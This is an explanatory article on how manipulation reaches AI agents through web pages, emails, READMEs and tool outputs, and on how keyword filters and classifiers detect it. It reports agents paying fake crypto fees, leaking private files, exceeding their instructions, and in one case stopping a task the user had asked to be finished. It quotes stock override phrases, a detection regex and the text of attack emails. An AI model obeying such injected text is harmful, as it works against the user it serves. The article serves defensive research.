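# Detecting manipulation in what AI agents read: classifiers built on taxonomies compared with keyword filters

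## How hostile text reaches an AI agent, and what a filter does

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as browsing the web, sending email or running code, to carry out a task for a user. Much of what it reads comes from neither the user nor the operator (the company or person running the agent). Web pages, emails, files and the results of the agent's tool calls are all inbound content, and a stranger who can write into any of them can try to mislead the agent. One common defense is a detector, a filter that checks each piece of inbound content before the agent reads it. The simplest detectors search for suspicious phrases. Others are classifiers, which learn from examples. Some classifiers sort text using a taxonomy, which is a fixed set of categories (here, kinds of manipulation) with rules for assigning text to them.

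### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists files. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

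Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. On the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second it opens two files, on the third it edits one and reruns the tests, and on the fourth it reports that they pass. The model receives new text on three of those four turns, and a larger task can involve dozens of tool calls in sequence.

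All of this text goes into one context window, the maximum amount of text (counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words) that a model can handle in one call. The operator's instructions, the user's request, a web page from ten minutes ago and the model's own earlier replies all stay in the window between turns, and every new action depends on all of them. A hostile sentence can therefore affect the agent on a later turn even if it has no effect when the agent first reads it. When the window fills up, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost at that point, so the summary could omit the user's own instructions.

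### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Older software had a version of this problem and largely solved it. Some websites build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types a fragment of a command instead of a username, and the database runs it. Parameterized queries fix this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models have no equivalent fix. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and it does this the same way whether the text is an order from the user or a paragraph from a stranger's web page.

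Models have labels and training in place of a boundary. The surrounding software tags each piece of text with a role, such as system (the operator's instructions), user or tool output, and OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions according to how much each source should be trusted. OpenAI reports that this training makes the models more robust to attacks in tool outputs. But this prioritization is still a learned tendency, and two sets of experiments from 2026 give some idea of how unreliable it can be.

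Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only their delivery, not their wording, across almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines shared a message, 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, they also sent an operator's policy first in the system message, which is supposed to carry the most authority. Every model, in every setting tested, followed the policy less often there than when the same words were sent as a labeled user message. By the team's keyword count, at most 3% of the replies that picked a side in a two-way conflict flagged or hedged the conflict.

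In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to recognize which role tag surrounded a text, using training texts that were identical apart from the tag. When they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, the tags made almost no difference to the results for passages written in the style of the model's private reasoning. The probes gave these passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% under tags that marked them as the user's words. This matters for security because, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

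Both results come from open-weight models. The strongest commercial models may keep sources apart better, but nobody can guarantee that a model will always do so. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics.

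An agent can't ignore every instruction in inbound content, because some of those instructions are part of its job. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool output that reads "to confirm, enter the code sent to your inbox". They found that models trained against injection sometimes stopped at this kind of step. In one case, the undefended model fetched a verification code and completed a password change, while the defended one stopped and asked the user for the code, even though the user had explicitly asked it to finish the task end to end. A detector has the same problem, because if it flagged every sentence that tells the reader to do something, it would flag a lot of ordinary email.

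### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow the instructions of the text's author instead of those of the model's user or operator. It is one kind of manipulation, which also includes false claims, pressure and slanted framing. In the direct form, the author types the text into the model's input. The name comes from *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), published in September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted an example. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was itself an instruction to ignore the directions and print a joke, and GPT-3 printed the joke. Willison hoped at the time for a defense similar to the parameterized queries used in databases. Seven months later he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the model architectures of the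 time.

In the indirect form, the hostile text arrives in content the agent reads, and its author never interacts directly with the agent. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on real products, including Bing's chatbot. David C gives the example of a job applicant's CV with hidden text instructing the recruiter's model to approve the candidate for interview. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains white text that the user can't see, instructing the agent to first forward any email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.

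Attackers have tried this outside the laboratory. In July 2026, SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reported on a website, found by the security company Zscaler, that offered a fake Python library. Hidden text on the page told AI agents to pay a small "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested an agent with 26 models, and the agent paid when running on four of them.

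It is harder to say how common such pages are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Google scanned an archive of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. That relative increase doesn't show how common they are, and many of the other injections Google found were pranks or harmless requests. Another company, Forcepoint, found live examples partly by searching for phrases like "Ignore previous instructions", which will tend to miss attacks that are worded differently. Neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

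### Where the filter sits

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The agent calls a tool, and the detector reads the output before it enters the context window. The detector returns a score, typically between 0 and 1, or a category. Ordinary software then passes the item on, removes it, marks it with a warning, or blocks the task until a human has looked.

Companies handle flagged content differently. The deployments that Liu models either drop a flagged output or stop and ask. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's detector scans file contents, web pages and other tool outputs, and adds a warning to treat content as suspect if it looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes automated systems that scan for injection attempts and block them in real time.

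Marking suspicious text does the least damage when the detector is wrong, but it leaves hostile text in the context window and relies on the model to follow the warning. Removing the text is more reliable, but a false alarm does more harm. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks an agent to update a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a one-line confirmation, and PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gives that line the maximum score of 1.00. A system that removes flagged text would fail this task even though nothing malicious had happened.

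Detectors are popular largely because they are easier to add than the alternatives, which are to train the model itself to resist manipulation or to redesign the system so that untrusted text never reaches the part that plans actions. David C puts more weight on hard limits to what an agent can do than on keeping bad text out, and warns readers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

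Four kinds of detector come up often. A keyword filter flags text that contains listed words or patterns. A simple statistical classifier counts features of a text, often just its words, and computes a weighted sum of the counts, using weights learned from labeled examples. A guard model, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, is a small model trained to score text for prompt injection. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether a text is manipulative.

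The judges in Liu's tests received the user's request and one tool output, and answered whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These judges had 7 and 8 billion parameters, while most of the guard models had well under a billion, so each verdict takes much more computation. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) notes that every kind of detector has its own fixed trade-off between safety, usefulness and delay. Rules and trained classifiers are the two most familiar kinds. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that rules are fast and highly precise on attack wording they already cover, and that trained classifiers handle paraphrases better but are prone to false alarms on innocent questions about prompt injection itself.

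### How to measure a detector

A detector tested on 100 hostile and 900 harmless texts might flag 80 of the hostile texts and 9 of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| All texts | 89 | 911 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hostile texts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Many papers call it the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hostile, here 80 out of 89, or about 90%. It drops as attacks become rarer among the texts the detector reads. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 97.1% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would still score 90%.

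A false positive rate of 1% per text can also add up, since an agent may read many texts during one task. If the errors were independent, an agent that read 20 harmless tool outputs would get at least one false alarm about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Most detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but lower recall, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs that Liu drew from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With the threshold high enough to hold false alarms to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the AgentDojo injections. At the same false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of the attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants them in emails, tables and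 coding questions. Both recall figures are slightly inflated because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts he used for the test.

Researchers often want one number that does not depend on a threshold, and the usual choice is the AUC, or area under the curve. (The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves.) It equals the chance that a random hostile text scores above a random harmless one:

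AUC = P(score of a hostile text > score of a harmless text), with ties counting as half.

Suppose two hostile texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each hostile text with each harmless one gives six pairs. The hostile text scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC can mislead because it averages over every threshold, including those nobody would use. For example, a detector has an AUC of 0.95 if it scores 5% of harmless texts above all the hostile ones and the other 95% below them. Most readers would consider that a good result, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector catches no hostile texts.

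## Keyword filters: what they catch and what they miss

A keyword filter first normalizes the text so that trivial differences in typing or encoding do not prevent a match. This usually means converting everything to lowercase, collapsing runs of spaces and line breaks, decoding HTML codes and replacing unusual Unicode characters with plain equivalents. The filter then compares the text with a list of patterns and flags the text if any pattern matches.

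Programmers usually write the patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation that describes many similar strings at once. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) lists ten that help protect an intrusion detection system from hostile documents. One of them is:

`ignore\s+(previous|all|prior)\s+(instructions?|labels?|classifications?)`

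Here `\s+` stands for one or more whitespace characters, the vertical bars separate alternatives, and a question mark makes the letter before it optional. The pattern matches 18 phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and "ignore prior labels". It does not match "ignore all previous instructions", because it allows only one word between the verb and the noun. Someone who noticed this gap could fix it in a few seconds.

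Several other patterns on the list match text that says something is benign or needs no action, since an attacker would want that result from an intrusion detector. A chatbot needs different patterns. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) screen users' messages with a pattern library and a classifier. They describe three types of direct attack: instruction override (telling the model to disregard what came before), role hijacking (telling it that it is now a different, unrestricted assistant) and system prompt extraction (asking it to repeat its operator's instructions).

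Writing every variant by hand is tedious, so some filters generate them. Turgeman (2024) explained in *Can we solve prompt injection now?* that Rebuff, an open-source detector, stored verbs, adjectives, prepositions and objects common in injections and combined them into phrases. Three verbs (ignore, disregard, forget), three adjectives (previous, prior, earlier) and three objects (instructions, commands, rules) give 27 phrases, and a fourth verb adds nine more, but all of these phrases have the same structure.

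### Searching 1.2 billion web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) used a much longer list in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* to estimate how much prompt injection is already on the web. Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

They considered machine-learning detectors, including a kind that measures how well a language model can predict a page's text, but judged that these would take too much computation at this scale. In a separate test, reported in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) measured less than 1 millisecond per item for a regex filter and 6 to 88 milliseconds for various models running in batches. At 6 milliseconds a page, 1.2 billion pages would take one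 machine 83 days. The true figure would be much higher, because the pages averaged around 180 kilobytes, far more than most guard models can read at once.

To build the list, Khodayari and colleagues collected known injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations. They picked out the recurring structures, such as overriding instructions, changing the model's role and extracting its context, then substituted other verbs, targets and identities into each one. This gave them 3,963 distinct phrases, which they call indicators. They searched pages with the Aho–Corasick algorithm because checking for each phrase in turn would have been far too slow. The algorithm merges all the phrases into one tree and reads the page once. At each character it either moves further down the tree or falls back to the longest partial match still possible. Search time depends on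 the length of the page and hardly at all on the number of phrases.

The search produced 31,206 matches. Of these, 27,860 came from Common Crawl and the rest from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

Many of the matches were not injections. For each match, the team saved 1,000 characters of context and recorded where the phrase appeared, such as in a comment or a block of code. They grouped matches that shared these features, and two reviewers inspected a random sample of 1,000 to learn what false matches looked like, which were typically tutorials, source code and documentation. The reviewers then applied their labels to similar matches, opened representative pages in a browser, and read the remaining unresolved matches one by one. A match counted only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, rather than quoting or describing one. The team made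 an exception for HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page, and accepted every match there because no standard header would contain such phrases.

The team confirmed 12,075 of the Common Crawl matches, a precision of 43%. Without the headers, which nobody had to check, precision drops to about 30%. The result by site is similar, with confirmed injections on only 285 of the 999 hosts that had at least one match. These are poor figures for a filter that would act on its own, even though the team compiled its list carefully.

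### What the search found

The confirmed injections in Common Crawl were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed 81% of them on their own sites. Most of the others were in material that people post on platforms, such as job advertisements, and about 2% were in comments and other user posts. When the team looked up archived copies from a year earlier, 66% of those pages already contained an injection.

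Including the finds from Censys and Shodan, there were 15,387 confirmed injections, and people had copied most of them from one another or from common sources. 54 templates covered 95% of the total. The most common one, which tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times, and the regular expression quoted above would miss it. Forcepoint's researchers also found templates shared across domains and took this as a sign of organized tooling, according to Help Net Security, but Khodayari and colleagues say their data does not show coordination.

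About 87% of the injections were invisible to a human visitor. Most of these were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and metadata. Others were hidden with tricks like tiny or low-contrast text.

The team also labeled each injection by its apparent aim, sometimes with more than one label.

| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems | 8,894 | Output random numbers or endless repeated text |
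| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | Include a set phrase in the reply |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Improving someone's reputation | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Thousands of these came from people trying to keep AI systems away from their work, which is hardly an attack in the usual sense. Their text can still disrupt an agent that has a legitimate reason to read the page, and a keyword filter can't distinguish their motive from an attacker's.

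Of the injections, 99% contained instructions for the model to abandon its task, 43% added language meant to remove its restrictions, and 19% used urgency or claims of authority. The first figure is partly a result of the search method. The team searched for phrases that override instructions, so it was unlikely to find pages that mislead an agent in other ways. To sort the injections by technique, the team used a language model that estimates whether one text implies another, and checked the labels by hand. It decided against keywords because they are too sensitive to wording.

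The team gave 13 models 100 pages containing these injections, each page in four formats, and asked for summaries. The models followed the injected instruction in about 80 of 5,200 runs. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, while the two commercial models did so in 5 of 800. Summarizing a page is an easier test than running an agent with tools, but the result suggests that good models already tend to resist the best-known phrases, which are the ones a keyword filter catches most reliably.

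### Google's scan of the same archive

Google scanned Common Crawl too, and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It first searched for popular phrases such as "ignore … instructions" and "if you are an AI". It then used its Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the document. Finally, people reviewed the results. Google needed the later stages because most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

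Google found broadly similar kinds of injection to those in the other study. Besides the pranks, there were attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that directed them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found instructions to delete all the files on a user's computer, though it thought they were unlikely to work. Attempts to steal data were few and unsophisticated.

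Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections by repeating this scan on several editions of the archive, so the figure covers only pages that use popular phrases. If attackers changed their wording, the scan could show a fall even while attacks increased.

Neither scan can find an attack that uses none of the listed words. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound and say it may miss injections that are implicit, disguised, in other languages or new. Nobody knows how many injections it missed. Measuring the list's recall would require reading a random sample of the pages that did not match. If the missed injections are about as rare as the confirmed ones, a sample of 100,000 pages would contain roughly one.

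### Two kinds of error

A keyword filter misses hostile text that uses different words, and it flags harmless text that quotes an attack.

Keyword filters can miss many attacks. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a rule-based scanner from Cisco that looks for coercive language in tool descriptions, the text that describes each tool to an agent. The scanner caught only 116 of 731 hostile sessions, partly because its rule for coercive language relied on exact phrases and the test attacks worded the same kind of demand differently. But the test was hard for any text filter, because 52 of the 82 malicious tool servers changed only their behavior, not their descriptions.

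The recall of keyword filters varies widely between tests. A filter with 75 patterns caught 14.1% of attacks in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), whereas Rai's regex filter caught 68.8%, with a false positive rate of 12.9%. A language model wrote Rai's attacks, and some reused stock phrases about overriding previous instructions. A keyword filter's recall probably depends as much on how closely the test attacks resemble its list as on the filter itself.

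Rules can also catch some rewordings. *Beyond Pattern Matching* tested a set of detectors on 50 artificial business documents, 30 of which contained paraphrased injections. Together they caught 22 of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. Regex rules and a component that allows for word substitutions made many of the detections. The system caught every attempt to steal data, hijack the model's role or misuse a tool, but only three of six instruction overrides and one of six attempts to extract the system prompt. This is possibly because an attack aimed at a particular tool or piece of data has to mention it somehow, while an instruction to ignore earlier text can be worded in many ways. That is only a guess, since the test included just six attacks of each type.

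The second error is hard to fix by improving the list, because the same sentence can be harmless in one context and hostile in another. Rai's example is "Delete all previous output", which is ordinary in a disk utility manual but suspicious in a news article. In a test with 120 pairs of texts, both texts in each pair contained the same sentence of this kind, but the context was harmless in one and hostile in the other. The regex filter judged both texts correctly in 17.5% of the pairs.

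Changing the keyword list often trades missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse. A rule that flags "disregard" only before "previous instructions" will miss many attacks, but broadening it to cover any mention of something previous will also flag "please disregard my previous email".

Some manipulation contains no instruction. Rai also ran the filter on 300 passages that state falsehoods to make a model give a wrong answer, and it caught none. Rai's own detector, a small language model trained to spot injected instructions, did little better, catching 2 of the 300.

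### The case for keeping keyword rules

The most obvious advantage of keyword filters is speed. An agent may read dozens of tool outputs in one task, and a filter that checks each one in less than a millisecond adds no noticeable delay. The filter also runs on an ordinary processor, with no model to host.

Keyword rules are easy to audit. An engineer can see exactly which phrase caused a page to be flagged, and can delete a rule that raises too many false alarms, knowing in advance what will change. If a new attack phrase starts to spread, someone can add it within minutes, whereas retraining a classifier takes longer and may change its verdicts on unrelated texts. Attack templates are heavily reused on the web, so maintaining even a short list of phrases can stop many copied attacks.

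Hostile text can't persuade a keyword filter, and this advantage is the hardest to get any other way. An LLM judge has to read the text to assess it, and may end up following it. Khodayari and colleagues list this as a drawback of using language models as detectors. Something similar happened in six runs of their experiment, where a model recognized the injected instruction as malicious and then followed it anyway. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) found a weakness in the part of Rebuff that asks a language model for a verdict, and proposed a fix. They also compared three open-source detectors on 11,000 attempts to extract a system prompt, and recommended Vigil, which combines fixed rules with other methods, for cases where false alarms must be as rare as possible.

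Google's scan used keywords to select pages for closer analysis and ignored the rest. That is reasonable in research, where a missed page only makes the count too low. If a filter protecting an agent worked the same way, every text without a listed phrase would reach the agent. Keyword rules are safer there as an extra check, with a detector that does not depend on exact wording checking whatever they let through.

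## What counts as manipulating an agent

Anyone building a detector that does not depend on exact wording has to decide what it should look for instead. The usual term is "manipulation", which is hard to define even when the target is a person.

### From people to software

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning, often because it is hidden. Others define it as trickery, which leads someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason. A third group defines it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or sulking. Each account has counterexamples. For example, guilt trips are rarely hidden, and peer pressure need not deceive anyone.

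The concept of trickery applies most easily to software, because an agent may act on a false statement whether or not the model has beliefs in the human sense. The concept of hidden influence applies only in part. For example, white text on a white page is hidden from the user, but the model reads it like any other text.

Pressure doesn't fit neatly as a way of manipulating agents, because an agent loses nothing if a stranger is displeased. In practice, an author can put pressure on an agent by describing what its user stands to lose. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email asking an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Pressure of this kind is largely a factual claim, and if the claim is true, the email is useful to the user.

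People who fall for manipulation usually bear the harm themselves, but when an agent falls for it, the user bears the harm. The definition therefore has to refer to the user's interests. It also has to address intent, because an outdated manual can mislead an agent badly and few people would call that manipulation. But requiring a deliberate plan to do harm would exclude marketers who never think about the user. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose view the encyclopedia describes, argues that it is enough to aim at getting one's way while being reckless about the means.

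A workable definition is that someone manipulates an agent when they try to steer it through inbound content that uses an instruction they have no authority to give, a false claim, pressure or slanted framing. They must also either intend to work against the user's interests or not care about them.

The user's interests include the limits the user has set. In an example from *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), an organization authorizes its agent to draft an event brief, and another agent urges it to publish it. The brief may be entirely accurate, but nobody has approved publication. Boots counts a deceptive request as an attempt even if the agent refuses it. A detector should follow the same rule, because it classifies the text before the agent acts.

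Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation can cover every case. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, identifying the specific feature that makes people object matters more than defining manipulation. Designers of detectors mostly identify such features when they divide manipulation into categories.

### Four things that filters confuse

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room, and the hotel's page contains one of the following.

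| Kind of text | Example | What a detector would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction without authority | A request for the user's other travel bookings | What the user has authorized |
| False claim of fact or authority | A notice that the user has already agreed to a deposit | Whether the claim is true |
| Persuasion or slanted framing without an instruction | The hotel's best reviews beside its rivals' worst, all genuine | What the page leaves out |
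| Legitimate instruction to machines | A request that booking agents enter an arrival time | What the user has authorized |

The request for other bookings and the request for an arrival time have the same grammar, and both may address a machine directly, so only the user's task distinguishes them. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) grade requests by how well they fit the user's goal. If a user only wants to read product reviews, a page that gets the agent to download software conflicts with that goal. If a user wants to join a website, a request for a bank card number seems consistent with the goal but may go too far. Such requests are the hardest to judge, because some users would have agreed to them. Knowing who sent a request is also not enough to tell whether it is manipulative because, as Boots points out, a sender can be who it claims to be and still have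 no right to ask for the action.

False claims can be impossible to spot from the text alone. In an example from *Utility Under Attack* (2026), an attacker plants a false memory in an AI assistant that the user has 15 Spotify playlists, when the real number is 20. The planted text contains no instruction, and nothing in its wording or structure distinguishes it from a true memory.

Slanted framing can be true. The encyclopedia cites some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon describes it as having a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. Philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who chooses the wording for this reason is manipulating the patient. A definition that counted all slanted text would cover most advertising, so the definition has to depend partly on the author's attitude to the user, which a detector can't observe.

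### Five hard cases

A README, the file that explains how to install and use a software project, may tell the reader to run an installer. This instruction is legitimate because a user who asks an agent to set up the project has in effect authorized the ordinary steps in that file. But Liu left two detectors out of his comparison because they flagged every harmless README passage he gave them.

The same line is manipulative if its author knows that the installer does something harmful, but the evidence of that harm is in the installer. In a test in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Claude Opus scrolled carefully through a README and then ran its setup script without opening the script. Neither of the two models tested printed the script's contents in any run. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that coding agents reliably notice blatantly misspelled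 package names but almost always miss setup instructions that send them to an untrusted source.

Sometimes the README itself contains the harmful step. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took a collection of 500 real READMEs and added instructions to leak private files. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, complied up to 85% of the time. These instructions are manipulative even when they are worded helpfully, because a request to install software does not cover uploading private files. None of the fifteen people who reviewed some of the files for clarity identified an added instruction as suspicious. Neither the 12 rule-based scanners nor the 6 language models that Kao and colleagues tested could detect the instructions reliably without too many false alarms.

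A security paper that quotes an attack is not manipulative, because its author is describing the attack, not trying to steer an agent with it. Philosophers of language call this the difference between using a sentence and mentioning it. Someone who tells a visitor "Leave the room" uses the sentence to give an order, while someone who explains that "Leave the room" has three words only mentions it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tests whether language models can make this distinction, for example by asking a model to classify a quoted command and separately giving it the same command.

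Keyword filters can't make this distinction, as the scans of Common Crawl showed, and they did even worse on GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 injection phrases. Excluding text from AI review tools and repository owners left 123 matches, of which 116 were false. Of the false matches, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, 12 were tests of detectors and similar software, and 53 were ordinary English, such as "new instructions". In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), harmless discussion of security or platforms accounted for 26% of one trained detector's sampled false alarms, and harmless technical instructions for another 30%.

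A glowing product review from a sincere reviewer is an opinion, which is what readers expect from a review. Boots excludes honest disagreement and authorized persuasion from social engineering, and it makes sense to apply the same exception here. If the seller posts the same words while posing as a customer, the review becomes manipulative because it misrepresents who wrote it. Boots records a case as indeterminate when the evidence does not establish the sender's purpose, but a detector that must either pass or flag the review can't do that.

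Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work emails. The two emails in each pair differ by one clause. In one version, the sender claims that the user's email assistant already has permission to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, the sender makes an ordinary request or mentions that an automated reply would be fine. Given only the email, two of Meta's guard models, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, distinguished the versions with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59, close to guessing.

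This was a harsh test, since neither version contained the vocabulary that such models learn to recognize. It also treated every claim of permission as an attack, although in a real company some of these claims would be true, a possibility central to the paper's argument. If an email says that a department head has approved a travel refund, the agent's response should depend on whether the approval is real. A filter that always blocked such claims would block the genuine ones too.

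An agent can also be wrong to carry out an innocent request. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still replied to about 50% of the neutral emails. The colleague had not manipulated anyone. The agent exceeded its instructions, so flagging the email would wrongly blame the colleague.

A visible line asking AI systems to cite the page is a legitimate instruction. It doesn't harm the user and may give them a useful link. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found a more aggressive version in 50 prompts from 31 companies. Most told AI assistants to remember the company as a trusted source, or something similar. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links, which open the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in.

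This fits the definition of manipulation, even though these were real businesses that may well have thought of it as marketing. The user wanted a summary of one page, the company had no authority over what the assistant remembers, and a lasting bias harms anyone who later asks for neutral advice. The prompt also arrives in the user's input box, so its role label wrongly marks it as the user's words.

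### The email that OpenAI published

Real attacks often combine several of these elements. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reproduces most of an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The sender opens with a pleasantry, mentions restructuring materials that the recipient supposedly raised at a meeting the previous Thursday, and then lists three tasks. Two are routine office work, finishing some job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team. The other is to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox.

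The sender then tells the recipient's AI assistant that it has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles for this task. The last step is for the assistant to submit the name and address to what the sender calls a compliance system. In OpenAI's testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might have information about their new employee process.

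The attack in this email relies on an invented earlier agreement and a claim of permission. The email contains no override phrase or other stock request that keyword filters usually look for. The attack also fits the user's task, because an agent told to check every source about new employees could easily treat looking up an employee's profile as part of the job.

If the meeting, the permission and the compliance system were all real, this would be an ordinary request from human resources. OpenAI compares detecting such a text to detecting a lie. A rule that flags emails mentioning the reader's assistant would also flag the harmless emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test whose senders say an automated reply would be fine.

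The 50% figure comes from one email and one user request, and OpenAI does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI also says that most attacks of this general kind against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses.

### Whether persuasion moves agents

The email doesn't show whether its persuasive parts made a difference. Korgul, Yang and colleagues tested persuasion more systematically in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025). They gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as looking up the details of an event, on clones of six websites (Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork). Each page contained planted text with a button or link, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked it.

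The team wrote 35 versions of the text by combining seven principles of persuasion, taken from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, with five techniques for manipulating language models. They tested six models with every version on every task, for a total of 3,780 runs. The agents clicked in 948 of them, or 25%. The rate was 13% for GPT-5, 17% for Llama 4 Maverick, 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 27% for GPT-OSS-120B, 30% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama's low rate may partly reflect weak ability, since it completed only 22% of the tasks without an attack.

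Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the successful attacks. Every principle appeared in 540 runs, so dividing a principle's successes by 540 gives its success rate.

| Principle | What it appeals to | Successes in 540 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Other people have done this | 172 | 32% |
| Consistency | It follows from an earlier commitment | 170 | 31% |
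| Reciprocity | A favor deserves a return | 134 | 25% |
| Scarcity | Time or supply is running out | 130 | 24% |
| Authority | Someone official requires it | 130 | 24% |
| Liking | The request is friendly | 113 | 21% |
| Unity | Sender and reader belong together | 99 | 18% |

The wording matters, but the benchmark has no version without persuasion, so we can't tell how much persuasion adds. Other features mattered more. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail clone, three models clicked a planted button in 46 to 66% of runs and a planted link in 6 to 9%. Changing up to a fifth of the text to mention the user's task raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 19% on one calendar task and from 7% to 17% on one food delivery task. Of the five manipulation techniques, telling the model to ignore its instructions worked least often, in about 15% of runs, while the most effective technique worked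 in 31%.

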